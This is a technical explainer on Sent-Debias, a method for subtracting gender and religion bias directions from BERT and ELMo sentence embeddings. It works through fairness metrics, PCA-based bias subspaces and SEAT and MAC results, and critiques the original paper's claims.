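# SentBias (Sent-Debias): removing bias directions from sentence embeddings, and what it does to equality of performance across groups

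## Sentence embeddings, the name SentBias, and what equal performance means

Sent-Debias is a method for reducing social bias in sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use to represent sentences. Liang, Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University introduced it in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations* (2020). The method estimates the directions in which embeddings shift when someone changes "he" to "she" in a sentence, or "church" to "mosque", and subtracts those directions from the embeddings. It is appealing largely because it works after training. In 2020, training a large language model took hundreds of machines several weeks, so correcting the embeddings takes far less computing than retraining the model whenever somebody finds a new bias.

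Other researchers have since tried the method on stereotype tests, toxic comment filters, hate speech detection and the classification of job biographies. Their results are hard to compare, partly because the researchers define "fair" differently. Even if a model stops linking women with family and men with careers, a classifier built on it may still make more mistakes about women than about men. The published tests often measure the effect of Sent-Debias on either the link or the mistakes, but not both.

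### From a sentence to a decision

A sentence encoder is a neural network that turns a text of any length into a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector, called a sentence embedding. Many of the experiments below use BERT, a text encoder that Google researchers released in 2018. Its base version produces 768 numbers. A single number rarely means anything a person could name, but the vectors are useful when compared, because texts with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* that this makes embeddings useful for search, for grouping documents, and as input for a classifier, which is the use that matters here.

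BERT splits a text into words and word fragments and gives each a vector. Twelve layers of computation then mix the vectors, so that the one for "bank" reflects whether "river" or "loan" is nearby. This still leaves one vector per word or fragment. To get a single vector for the sentence, engineers either average them, a step called pooling, or take the vector of a special marker that the software puts at the start of every text.

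The network learns these abilities in pretraining, from large amounts of unlabelled text. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes the main exercise, in which the training program hides a fraction of the fragments, usually 15%, and adjusts the network until it fills the gaps well. The texts contain patterns in who does which job and who is described in which words. These patterns help the network guess hidden words, so it can learn them without being instructed about gender or religion.

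A classifier on top of the embedding can be very small. For each possible label it multiplies the 768 numbers by 768 weights, adds up the products and adds a constant:

score = W · v + b

Here v is the embedding, W holds the weights and b holds the constants. With two labels, "hateful" and "harmless", there are 1,536 weights and two constants. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, so scores of 2 and 0 become about 0.88 and 0.12. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the classifier's errors on labelled examples.

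During this training, engineers can keep the encoder's weights fixed or update them too, which is called fine-tuning. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) showed in *BERT* that adding one output layer and fine-tuning gave the best results then known on eleven language tasks. But fine-tuning complicates bias removal because it produces a different encoder for each task, and bias directions estimated on the old encoder may not fit the new one. Liang and colleagues therefore estimated the directions again after each round of fine-tuning.

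Encoders of this type are old for the field but still useful. *GLiGuard* (2026) reports that its small encoder for content moderation came within 1.7 points of the best of several systems 23 to 90 times larger at detecting unsafe prompts.

### One method, several names

Liang and colleagues write the method's name as SENT-DEBIAS, and their code repository is named *sent debias*. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy call it "SentenceDebias" in their benchmark code.

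The label "SentBias" comes from Lin, He and colleagues (2023), in *Model and Evaluation*, a study of hate speech detection in English, Italian, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. They list "SENT-DEBIAS BERT", credited to Liang and colleagues, among five comparison methods, but their result tables have a row headed "SentBias" instead. The two names can safely be treated as the same method because the other four methods each have their own row. Below, "SentBias" refers only to the results of Lin and colleagues, and "Sent-Debias" to the method in general.

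Anyone searching for the Sent-Debias code can easily mistake another project for it. *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (May, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT), which tests for stereotyped associations in sentence embeddings. The code for SEAT is in a repository called *sent bias*, whose installation instructions set up a software environment named "sentbias". This software measures bias but does not remove it. The confusion is more likely because Liang and colleagues used SEAT to evaluate Sent-Debias.

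### Measuring performance, overall and by group

Suppose a platform runs a hate speech classifier on 200 posts, 100 by younger authors and 100 by older ones. In each group, 20 posts are hateful and 80 are harmless. The platform then updates the classifier and runs it on the same posts. All the numbers are invented.

| Version and authors | Hateful, flagged | Hateful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, passed |
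| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before, younger | 16 | 4 | 8 | 72 |
| Before, older | 14 | 6 | 12 | 68 |
| Before, everyone | 30 | 10 | 20 | 140 |
| After, younger | 19 | 1 | 4 | 76 |
| After, older | 11 | 9 | 16 | 64 |
| After, everyone | 30 | 10 | 20 | 140 |

Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are right. Before the update it is (30 + 140) / 200 = 85%.

The true positive rate is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags, here 30 / 40 = 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, here 20 / 160 = 12.5%. The rates are calculated over different posts, so a classifier can do well on one and badly on the other.

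Accuracy makes a classifier look better than it is when one class is rare. Only 8.9% of the Polish tweets that Lin and colleagues used carry the hate speech label, so a program that never flagged anything would be right about 91% of the time. The macro F-score corrects for this. An F-score combines precision (the share of posts given a label that were labelled correctly) with recall (the share of posts belonging to a class that were given its label; for the hateful class this is the true positive rate). The formula is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the table, the hateful class has a precision of 30 / 50 = 0.60 and a recall of 0.75, which gives an F-score of 0.67. The harmless class has a precision of 140 / 150 = 0.93 and a recall of 140 / 160 = 0.875, which gives 0.90. The macro F-score is the average of the two, about 0.785. A program that never flagged a post would have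 an accuracy of 80% on these data but a macro F-score of only 0.44.

AUC is the chance that the classifier ranks a random hateful post above a random harmless one. It is normally calculated from the classifier's probabilities, before anyone picks a threshold for flagging. The table has only two ranks, flagged and passed, but they are enough to calculate an AUC. There are 40 × 160 = 6,400 pairs of one hateful and one harmless post. The hateful post ranks higher in 30 × 140 = 4,200 of them. Another 2,000 pairs tie, and a tie counts as half. So the AUC is (4,200 + 1,000) / 6,400 = 0.81. Guessing gives 0.5, and so does never flagging anything, since every pair then ties.

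The two rows for everyone are identical, so the update changed none of these overall measures, but it did change the results within each group. Before the update, the classifier found 16 of 20 hateful posts by younger authors (80%) and 14 of 20 by older authors (70%). Afterwards, it found 95% and 55%. The TPR gap, which is the difference between the groups' true positive rates, grew from 10 percentage points to 40. The gap in false positive rates grew from 5 points (10% for younger authors and 15% for older ones) to 15 (5% and 20%). The classifier now flags more of older authors' harmless posts and misses more of their hateful ones.

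The true positive rate (TPR) gap, as later papers use it, goes back to *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). The paper trained classifiers to predict people's occupations from 397,340 online biographies. For each of 28 occupations, the gap is the share of women in that occupation whom the classifier placed correctly, minus the same share for men. Deleting first names and gendered words such as "she" and "Mr" made the gaps smaller while overall accuracy held up, but significant gaps remained.

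With 28 occupations there are 28 gaps, and researchers often want to summarize them in one number. *Does Representational Fairness Imply Empirical Fairness?* (Shen, Han and colleagues, 2022) squares the gap for each class, averages the squares and takes the square root, which gives large gaps extra weight. In the invented table, the gaps for the hateful and harmless classes are 0.10 and 0.05 before the update, which gives a combined figure of 0.08. After the update, the gaps are 0.40 and 0.15, and the combined figure is 0.30.

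A classifier can have a small gap between groups and still be useless. For example, a program that never flags anything has true and false positive rates of zero for every group, so it has no gap. Lin and colleagues use the term "false fairness" for a low bias score that a model gets by sorting most cases into the easy category, and they apply the term to SentBias.

The meaning of equal performance also depends on who the groups are. They can be the people a text is about. *PersonaHate* (2026) reports that Llama Guard 3, an openly available safety classifier, has an F-score of 85.5% on a hate speech test set overall, but 89.6% in the religion category and 78.3% in the sexuality category. The groups can also be the people who wrote the text, as in the data of Lin and colleagues. In *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), an emotion detector had a false positive rate of 25% on texts with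 few features of African American Vernacular English and 60% on texts with many.

Some performance gaps between groups reflect the test set more than the classifier. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026), the language model GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Eight of the 13 errors on statements about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which the test set included only for certain groups. When the researchers compared the same sentences across groups, the differences in false positives shrank towards zero, but the differences in missed hate speech persisted.

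### Three things called fairness

Papers on Sent-Debias and its rivals use "bias" and "fairness" for at least three properties.

Association bias is a model's tendency to link words for a group with stereotyped concepts, such as men's names with careers and women's names with family. SEAT measures it by comparing embeddings, without using a classifier or a practical task. A low score is weak evidence that a model is unbiased because, as May and colleagues warn, the test can reveal bias but cannot rule it out.

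Leakage is how well a person's group can be predicted from the embedding. Researchers measure it by training a second classifier to predict the group. Shen and colleagues treat that classifier's success rate as a lower bound, since a better classifier might recover more. Removing obvious clues from the text does not stop leakage. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026) used 24,000 synthetic CVs, half of them women's. With names, pronouns and titles removed, classifiers using embeddings from nine models still identified gender correctly 74.5% to 80.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

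Equality of performance means that a classifier works equally well for each group, and it can be defined more or less strictly. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates (TPRs), and equalised odds also requires equal false positive rates. A looser standard, demographic parity, requires only that the classifier flag the same share of each group's posts, whether or not the flags are correct. Demographic parity can largely miss a widening gap in performance. In the invented update, the classifier went from flagging 24% of younger authors' posts to 23%, and from 26% of older authors' posts to 27%, while the TPR gap quadrupled.

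Sent-Debias modifies sentence embeddings. Such methods assume that removing bias from the embedding will lead to more equal decisions, but Shen and colleagues found no meaningful correlation between leakage and equality of performance. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys measure leakage separately from equality of performance, which they assess by the share of the 100 best-qualified candidates a model recovers among men and among women.

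Equality of performance matters in content moderation because each error affects someone. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) found that 508 of 595 texts about gay people that Google's Perspective tool flagged as hateful were harmless. Hate speech that a filter misses stays up for its targets to read. In hiring, if a classifier overlooks women more often than men in an occupation where women are already a minority, women will make up an even smaller share of the people it correctly identifies, as De-Arteaga and colleagues proved.

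## How the method finds and removes a bias direction

Sent-Debias extends Hard-Debias, a method for single words that Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues introduced in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). They worked mainly with word2vec embeddings trained on Google News, in which every word has one fixed vector of 300 numbers. The difference between two vectors often reflects how the words differ in meaning. The difference between "man" and "woman" is close to the difference between "king" and "queen", so a program can complete "man is to king as woman is to ..." with "queen" by adding and subtracting vectors. The same arithmetic completes "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ..." with "homemaker".

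To find a gender direction, Bolukbasi and colleagues took ten pairs of words, such as she/he, woman/man and daughter/son, and looked for what the differences within the pairs had in common. A single pair would be unreliable because a word can have several meanings. "Man", for instance, is also a verb, as in "man the station". One direction accounted for most of the variation across the ten differences, so they treated it as the gender direction.

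Two further steps change the vectors. The neutralize step removes the gender component from words that should have none, such as "nurse", and leaves words like "queen" and "father" unchanged. The equalize step adjusts pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that they differ only in their gender components, which are equal and opposite. A neutralized word like "babysit" is then equally close to both.

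Both steps require someone to list the neutral words and the pairs to equalize. That is feasible for the 26,377 words that Bolukbasi and colleagues kept, but nobody can list all possible sentences. BERT's vectors also depend on context, so there is no single vector for "she" to compare with a single vector for "he".

### From word lists to a subtraction

Liang and colleagues get around this by building sets of sentences that differ in one word. They start with short word lists. The gender list has ten pairs, mostly everyday nouns and pronouns, plus the names John and Mary. The religion list has six triples, including "synagogue, church, mosque" and "rabbi, priest, imam". The words in each entry are supposed to differ in meaning only by gender or religion. This is truer of "he" and "she" than of "torah, bible, quran".

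Next, Sent-Debias collects natural sentences that contain a listed word and makes a second version of each by replacing that word with its counterpart. For example, a line from the television series *Friends* contains "in the man I love", and its second version has "woman" instead of "man". The other sentences come from Wikipedia articles, written film reviews, Reddit discussions and spoken video reviews. Average sentence length ranges from 8 words in *Friends* to 24 in Wikipedia.

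May and colleagues measured bias by putting each word into a simple frame such as "This is a ...". Liang and colleagues instead used natural sentences because they hypothesized that a given attribute has a single bias subspace across all sentences. If so, more varied sentences should give an estimate that depends less on any one topic or style. Hard-Debias already assumes that gender bias forms a linear subspace, and *Exploring the Linear Subspace Hypothesis in Gender Bias Mitigation* (2020) objects that there is no reason to expect this in advance of such a complex social phenomenon. Sent-Debias also assumes that the subspace stays the same from sentence to sentence.

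Swapping words mechanically also causes problems. The English list pairs "her" with "his", so a plain swap would turn "I saw her" into "I saw his". Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis (2020) found Dutch harder when they rebuilt the method for *Evaluating Bias In Dutch Word Embeddings*. They made 30,000 sentence pairs from Dutch Wikipedia but had to leave out the pronoun "zij" because it means both "she" and "they". They suspected that without the pronouns the method would capture less of how gender affects a Dutch sentence, and so remove less bias.

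The encoder then turns every sentence into a vector, and principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the vectors spread out most. It then finds the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. The first k directions form the bias subspace, and the user chooses k.

A larger k removes more information, including some that has little to do with bias. Kresin, Dieffi and Caspi (2026), in *What Does Debiasing Really Remove?*, measured this for word vectors. The first gender direction held about 48% of the variation in their pair differences, the first five held nearly 80%, and the first ten more than 93%. Removing the first direction brought "direct bias", the average size of neutral words' gender components, close to zero, which is nearly guaranteed because the method subtracts that component. But association bias, which they measured with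 the word-level test that SEAT extends to sentences, fell more slowly and unevenly as they removed more directions. Meanwhile, the vectors moved further from their original positions, and words kept fewer of their nearest neighbours.

The last step is the subtraction. If h is a sentence embedding and v₁ to vₖ are the bias directions, each of length 1, the new embedding is

h' = h − [(h · v₁)v₁ + ... + (h · vₖ)vₖ]

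Suppose an embedding has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and there is one bias direction, v = (0.6, 0.8). The dot product h · v is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2, so the component to subtract is 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6). This leaves

h' = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The dot product of h' and v is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the new embedding is at right angles to the bias direction.

If changing "he" to "she" in this sentence moves the original embedding three units along v, the new embedding is (3.8, 3.4). Its dot product with v is 5, and subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4) gives (0.8, −0.6) again. The two sentences now have the same embedding, so a classifier that receives only the embedding must make the same prediction for both.

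Real swaps don't all move embeddings in the same direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues found that the differences within gender pairs are not parallel, even for single words. If the swap moves the embedding from (2, 1) to (3, 2) instead, the subtraction gives (0.96, −0.72). The "he" and "she" versions still differ by (0.16, −0.12), and a classifier can use that difference. Liang and colleagues write that a vector orthogonal to the subspace "contains no bias", which is true only if bias means the component along the k directions they estimated.

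### Which average to subtract before PCA

The program has to subtract an average from the points before PCA measures how far they spread. The direction PCA finds depends on which average the program subtracts, and Liang and colleagues' main equation appears to use the wrong average.

Hard-Debias subtracts the average of each pair of word vectors from both vectors in the pair. If the two vectors are a and b, then a becomes a − (a + b)/2 = (a − b)/2 and b becomes (b − a)/2, so whatever the two words share cancels out.

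The equation for Sent-Debias, in contrast, reads

V = PCAₖ(all vectors w − μⱼ)

where V is the bias subspace and μⱼ is the average of all the sentences in class j. For gender, this means subtracting the average male sentence from every male sentence and the average female sentence from every female one. Both classes then have an average of zero. The average difference between them, which the method is supposed to find, has disappeared before PCA begins.

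Four invented embeddings show how much this matters. The first number represents the topic and the second the gender word.

| Sentence | Embedding | Minus pair average | Minus class average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The boy is coding | (0, 0) | (0, −1) | (−3, 0) |
| The girl is coding | (0, 2) | (0, 1) | (−3, 0) |
| The boy is playing | (6, 0) | (0, −1) | (3, 0) |
| The girl is playing | (6, 2) | (0, 1) | (3, 0) |

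Subtracting each pair's average leaves variation only in the second number, so PCA finds the gender direction (0, 1). Removing the component along this direction from the original embeddings leaves (0, 0) for both coding sentences and (6, 0) for both playing sentences, so the embeddings still differ by topic but no longer by gender.

Subtracting class averages leaves variation only in the first number, so PCA finds the topic direction (1, 0). Removing that direction leaves (0, 0) for both boy sentences and (0, 2) for both girl sentences. The method would then erase the difference between coding and playing and keep the difference between boys and girls.

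The failure would be less complete with actual sentences, because a swap moves some sentences further than others and class averages leave that unevenness in the data. But the data also contain all the differences in topic, length and style between Wikipedia and *Friends*, so the first few directions would probably reflect those much more than gender.

The most likely explanation is a slip in the notation. The algorithm summary in the same paper writes the average as μᵢ, and i elsewhere numbers the sentence pairs. Liang and colleagues also present their method as an extension of Hard-Debias, which uses pair averages, and Chávez Mulsa and Spanakis apply PCA to their Dutch sentence pairs in the same way as to word pairs. The instructions for the code that Liang and colleagues released include an option for switching debiasing on, but do not specify which average the program subtracts. Improved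 bias scores do not prove that the direction was the right one, because removing any large direction changes the similarities on which such scores depend.

There is similar confusion about Hard-Debias. Bolukbasi and colleagues write in one place that they applied PCA to the ten difference vectors. According to a comment in the source code of Responsibly, a Python package that re-implements the method, this is a mistake, because the original program centres both words of each pair on their midpoint. In theory the two versions give the same direction, since difference vectors need no further centring, as *VERB* (2021) notes. In software they can give different directions, because the PCA function in scikit-learn, a widely used library, automatically subtracts the average of its input. In the table, the girl-minus-boy difference is (0, 2) for both pairs, so the function would subtract the average,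 (0, 2), and leave only zeros.

Responsibly avoids this by entering both halves of each pair, (0, −1) and (0, 1), whose average is already zero. It also stops with an error if the first direction explains less than 50% of the variation, so the 48% that Kresin and colleagues report would narrowly fail.

The pair average extends easily to religion, where the program subtracts each triple's average from its three vectors. One direction is then rarely enough, because the three resulting vectors add up to zero and so lie in a plane, which takes two directions to describe.

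### Sentences that are rightly about gender

Hard-Debias does not remove gender from words whose meaning includes it. The reasoning, according to *Bias Score*, a paper on estimating gender bias in sentences, is that only neutral words can be biased, because the gender information in "man" or "woman" is correct.

In their experiments on practical tasks, Liang and colleagues applied the Sent-Debias subtraction to every sentence. They acknowledge that a program should not remove gender from a sentence like "she gave birth to me", but they had no practical way to separate neutral sentences from gendered ones. They warn that applying the subtraction to every sentence could hurt performance on data with many sentences that are not neutral.

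Hate speech data may well fit that description. A post saying that women should not be allowed to vote is hateful because of the group it names. If the subtraction weakens the signal from "women", the classifier loses evidence it needs. Removing the signal can also help if the classifier has learned to flag harmless posts for mentioning women. The algorithm makes the same subtraction in both cases.

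Liang and colleagues also skipped the equalize step, because equalizing "man" and "woman" would have required finding all the sentences in which the two words appear. They argue that the embeddings are still debiased without this step, because the component along the bias subspace is zero with or without it.

That is correct by their definition, but Hard-Debias treats a gendered pair differently. It keeps the opposite gender components of "grandmother" and "grandfather" and averages away their other differences. Sent-Debias removes the gender components of two matching sentences and keeps their other differences, such as the (0.16, −0.12) in the example above. A neutral sentence can therefore still be closer to the "grandmother" version of a sentence than to the "grandfather" version.

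(Equalizing has a cost of its own. As Bolukbasi and colleagues point out, people grandfather a regulation but never grandmother one, and a language model should know that.)

### Keeping the direction up to date

Fine-tuning changes the encoder, so Liang and colleagues had to find new bias directions for each task. They fine-tuned BERT for three passes through the task's training data, ran the swapped sentences through the fine-tuned model, and subtracted the bias component from each text's vector just before the final classification layer. This vector comes from the marker at the start of the text, although the software labels it "pooled output".

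The researchers also tested ELMo, an older encoder. Its weights stayed fixed, so they didn't need to estimate the gender direction again for each task. ELMo produces a vector for each word, so they averaged these vectors to find the gender direction, then subtracted it from each one. A small neural network used the corrected sequence to make the prediction.

Liang and colleagues left open whether some other method could withstand fine-tuning. *Debiasing Sentence Embedders through Contrastive Word Pairs* (2024) instead uses the swapped sentences during training, adding a penalty equal to the distance between the embeddings of a sentence and its swapped version. The encoder has to learn a task at the same time, because otherwise it could reduce the penalty to zero by giving every sentence the same embedding. This approach requires training the encoder but not estimating a bias direction.

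### Words about a group and texts by a group

Sent-Debias finds its directions using an encoder, a word list, a collection of sentences and a value for k. It does not use task labels, such as which posts are hateful, the group of a text's author, or the classifier's error rates. PCA ranks directions by how far the embeddings spread along them, which may not match how much each direction contributes to the classifier's mistakes.

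Sent-Debias aims to bring together the embeddings of similar texts that differ only in demographic information. In *FairLangProc*, a Python package of fairness methods, Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo (2025) describe the assumption behind embedding-based measures of bias as the idea that such embeddings should be close. Any effect Sent-Debias has on true or false positive rates is a side effect. Bolukbasi and colleagues observed early on that definitions of fair classification concern a set of individuals and a known task, and that word embeddings have neither.

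The effect on error rates also depends on whether the test data groups posts by the gender of their author or by the gendered words they contain. Suppose a woman posts "My son says he is tired". Subtracting the gender direction brings the embedding of this sentence closer to that of the swapped version, "My daughter says she is tired". But the author is a woman in both cases, even though the only gendered words in her original post are male. The subtraction is not designed to bring the embeddings of her posts closer to those of a man's posts.

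In the biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues collected, "she" usually refers to the person whose occupation the classifier has to predict. The swapped words therefore largely match the groups in the fairness test, so Sent-Debias at least acts on the relevant signal. Lin and colleagues compare groups of authors, which correspond much less closely to the swapped words. Removing a gender direction could still change the performance gap between male and female authors, since they may mention men and women at different rates, but the gap could grow as easily as shrink.

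Dialect shows the problem most clearly. Bolukbasi and colleagues noted that demographic groups write differently on social media, and that tools built on standard language may handle minority language badly. In *Analyzing Hate Speech Data along Racial, Gender and Intersectional Axes*, Maronikolakis, Baader and Schütze (2022) found that hate speech datasets disproportionately label tweets in African American English as hateful and offensive, and that BERT-based models pass this bias on. Balancing the training data could make the models fairer. A list of words like "he" and "she" would not reveal this dialect bias, because the tweets need not mention any group. To estimate a dialect direction the way Sent-Debias does, someone would have to rewrite whole sentences, changing spelling, grammar and vocabulary while keeping the meaning.

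## The 2020 tests on BERT and ELMo

Liang and colleagues tested whether Sent-Debias weakens stereotyped associations and whether the embeddings remain useful afterwards. They measured gender associations with SEAT and religious associations with the MAC score, then tested the debiased embeddings on three standard English tasks.

### How SEAT produces a score

SEAT compares four sets of sentences. In the career test, two sets contain men's and women's names in bare frames such as "This is Adam" and "This is Katie". The other two contain words for careers and for family in similar frames. The program compares the sentence embeddings by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For each name sentence w it calculates

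s(w) = average cosine with career sentences − average cosine with family sentences

The effect size d then compares the men's names with the women's:

d = (average s for men − average s for women) / standard deviation of s over all names

Suppose s is 0.03 and 0.01 for two men's names, and −0.01 and −0.03 for two women's names. The averages are 0.02 and −0.02, the standard deviation of all four values is about 0.022, and d is 1.79, close to its maximum of 2. Researchers conventionally call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. To check whether chance could explain the result, the program regroups the names at random many times. The p-value is the share of regroupings that give a bigger difference than the original grouping.

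Because d is calculated by dividing by the standard deviation, shrinking all four values of s to a tenth also shrinks the standard deviation and leaves d at 1.79. A method could therefore remove 90% of an association without changing the effect size. The effect size can also be zero when every name leans one way or the other, for example if s is 0.03 and −0.03 for the two men's names and the same for the two women's. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022) proved in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings* that a low effect size does not guarantee low bias.

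Cosines are also a doubtful measure for BERT because its vectors lie in a narrow cone. Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026), in *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, found an average cosine of 0.82 between randomly chosen BERT vectors. They corrected for this in seven models and reran ten association tests on each using WEAT, the word-level test that SEAT is based on. Of the 70 results, 22 switched between significant and not significant, including five of BERT's ten.

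When May and colleagues introduced SEAT, they found that two tests that should give similar results differed sharply for BERT. One measures whether a model associates men with maths and the other whether it associates men with science, and both contrast the technical field with the arts. One had a p-value of 0.00001 and the other 0.14. May and colleagues warned against treating the average size of significant effects as an absolute measure of bias, but Liang and colleagues still summarize their gender results with an average effect size.

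### Gender associations

Liang and colleagues ran six gender tests, three with names and three with general terms such as "man" and "woman". A positive score means that the embeddings link men with careers, maths or science and women with family or the arts. A negative score means the reverse. These are the results for BERT before any fine-tuning:

| Test | Before | After Sent-Debias |
| --- | --- | --- |
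| Career/family, names | +0.477 | −0.096 |
| Career/family, terms | +0.108 | −0.437 |
| Maths/arts, terms | +0.253 | +0.194 |
| Maths/arts, names | +0.254 | +0.194 |
| Science/arts, terms | +0.399 | −0.075 |
| Science/arts, names | +0.636 | +0.540 |

Debiasing reduced the average absolute score by 28%, from 0.354 to 0.256. Scores on the career test with names and the science test with terms fell almost to zero, while the score on the other science test remained above 0.5.

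The result on the career test with terms got worse. Sent-Debias lowered both career scores by similar amounts, 0.57 for names and 0.55 for terms. This brought the high score for names close to zero, but the score for terms was already near zero and fell well below it, so the embeddings in that test now linked women with careers and men with family.

This reversal is unlikely to be noise. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Contextual Word Embeddings* (Yarrabelly, Damodaran and Su, 2024) lists p-values for the six debiased scores, and only the science test with names is significant. But the significance test is one-sided and can detect only the stereotyped association. The career test with terms has a p-value of 0.997, which means that nearly every random regrouping gave a higher score than the real one, so a test for the reversed association would have been significant. Meade, Poole-Dayan and Reddy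 (2021) reran the six tests in *An Empirical Survey of the Effectiveness of Debiasing Techniques* and also saw this score move away from zero, although the average fell from 0.620 to 0.434.

The results are weaker for fine-tuned encoders, the ones people would use in practice. Liang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on three tasks: SST-2 (is a sentence from a film review positive or negative?), CoLA (is a sentence grammatically acceptable?) and QNLI (does a passage contain the answer to a question?). The averages below are calculated from their individual scores, except those for pretrained BERT.

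| Encoder | Average before | Average after | Tests that moved away from zero |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, pretrained | 0.354 | 0.256 | 1 of 6 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on SST-2 | 0.291 | 0.212 | 3 of 6 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on CoLA | 0.181 | 0.218 | 4 of 6 |
| BERT, fine-tuned on QNLI | 0.365 | 0.322 | 2 of 6 |
| ELMo | 0.345 | 0.333 | 2 of 6 |

Of the 30 scores, 18 moved towards zero, which supports the claim by Liang and colleagues that the method reduces bias on most tests. But the average rose for BERT fine-tuned on CoLA. For BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, most of the improvement comes from the maths test with names, where the score went from +1.153 to −0.755. This replaced a large stereotypical association with a nearly large one in the opposite direction. For BERT fine-tuned on QNLI, the score on the science test with terms went from −0.087 to +0.716. ELMo's scores barely changed.

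Fine-tuning on CoLA without any debiasing lowered BERT's average SEAT score from 0.354 to 0.181, a larger drop than Sent-Debias produced on the pretrained model. CoLA is a grammar task that was not designed to remove gender stereotypes, so a drop of this size is not strong evidence that a debiasing method has worked as intended. Liang and colleagues noticed that fine-tuning often lowers the scores, but they rejected it as a debiasing method because its effects are inconsistent.

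The comparisons after fine-tuning may also reflect chance differences between the trained encoders, not only the effect of the subtraction. Liang and colleagues released code with instructions to fine-tune one copy of BERT with debiasing on and another with it off, then evaluate both. The published table gives a single score for each condition and does not show how much scores vary between runs.

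### Religious associations

SEAT compares two groups at a time, so for Judaism, Christianity and Islam Liang and colleagues used MAC, short for mean average cosine similarity. Manzini, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Black is to Criminal as Caucasian is to Police*, introduced it for word embeddings. Despite its name, it averages cosine distances:

MAC = average of (1 − cosine) over all pairs of a group word and an attribute word

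The group words could be "church", "synagogue" and "mosque", for example, and the attribute words could be "violent" and "conservative". The score runs from 0 to 2. Manzini and colleagues treat values closer to 1 as less biased, because a cosine similarity of zero, which gives a score of 1, suggests no association. Hard-Debias moved their religion score from 0.859 to 0.934.

Sent-Debias moved the score from 0.035 to 0.379 for pretrained BERT, from 1.200 to 1.000 after SST-2 and from 0.243 to 0.757 after CoLA. All three moved towards 1. But Liang and colleagues are inconsistent about what the scores mean. Their table caption describes values closer to 1 as less biased, while their text treats the rise from 0.035 to 1.200 after fine-tuning on SST-2 as an increase in bias. By the caption's rule it was a large decrease. (The same passage quotes scores for a maths test that do not match the table.)

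MAC is a poor measure of unequal treatment because it doesn't compare the groups with one another. It would indicate bias if sentences about all three religions were equally close to "violent", and it could miss bias if one religion were much closer than the others, because the differences could cancel out in the average. Schröder and colleagues recommend against using MAC, partly because the vectors' closeness to one another can by itself produce a score that indicates bias.

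BERT's score of 0.035 looks like a case of this. It corresponds to an average cosine of 0.965, so the religious sentences and the attribute sentences all point in almost the same direction. Sent-Debias reduced the average cosine to 0.621. If each vector is modeled roughly as a part that all the sentences share plus an unrelated remainder, the subtraction must have removed over 90% of the shared part, measured by squared length. A direction that distinguishes Jewish, Christian and Muslim sentences should contain little of what they have in common. Much of the improvement may therefore come from spreading out BERT's crowded vectors and have little to do with religious stereotypes.

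### Do natural sentences help?

Liang and colleagues also compared Sent-Debias with simpler ways of debiasing a sentence, using the average over the six gender tests.

| Method | Average effect size |
| --- | --- |
| Original BERT | 0.354 |
| Average of debiased FastText word vectors | 0.565 |
| Average of debiased BERT word vectors | 0.861 |
| BERT, direction estimated from simple frames | 0.298 |
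| Sent-Debias, direction estimated from natural sentences | 0.256 |

They conclude that debiasing the words is not enough to debias the sentence, but the table doesn't quite establish this. FastText is a different set of embeddings, and averaging BERT's word vectors gives a different sentence embedding from the one in the first row. Without scores for these two averages before debiasing, we can't tell whether word-level debiasing made them better or worse.

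The last two rows are a cleaner comparison because they differ only in the sentences used to find the direction. Simple frames lowered the average by 0.056, and natural sentences lowered it by 0.098. This is reasonable evidence that natural sentences work better, since SEAT itself uses simple frames and should, if anything, have favoured them. Simple frames still achieved more than half of the improvement.

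Two further experiments varied the number and sources of the sentences used to estimate the gender direction. In one, the researchers divided 13,750 Wikipedia sentences into five equal parts and estimated the direction from every possible combination of parts. Using more sentences lowered average effect sizes for BERT fine-tuned on SST-2, but for QNLI the benefit soon levelled off. In the other, they kept the number of sentences at 1,080 but drew them from one to four sources: Reddit, film reviews, spoken video reviews and Wikipedia. Effect sizes tended to fall as the number of sources rose. The results for CoLA were similar in both experiments.

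Liang and colleagues also report that results varied less with more sentences, and take this as a sign that the method becomes more stable. The test's design explains part of this decrease. Any two combinations of four of the five Wikipedia parts share three parts, so their results should be similar, and there is only one way to use all five parts or all four sources.

### Performance on ordinary tasks

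The abstract states that Sent-Debias "preserves performance" on sentence-level tasks. The scores are as follows, with higher ones better:

| Encoder and task | Before | After | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT, SST-2 | 92.7 | 89.1 | −3.6 |
| BERT, CoLA | 57.6 | 55.4 | −2.2 |
| BERT, QNLI | 91.3 | 90.6 | −0.7 |
| ELMo, SST-2 | 89.6 | 90.0 | +0.4 |
| ELMo, CoLA | 39.1 | 37.1 | −2.0 |

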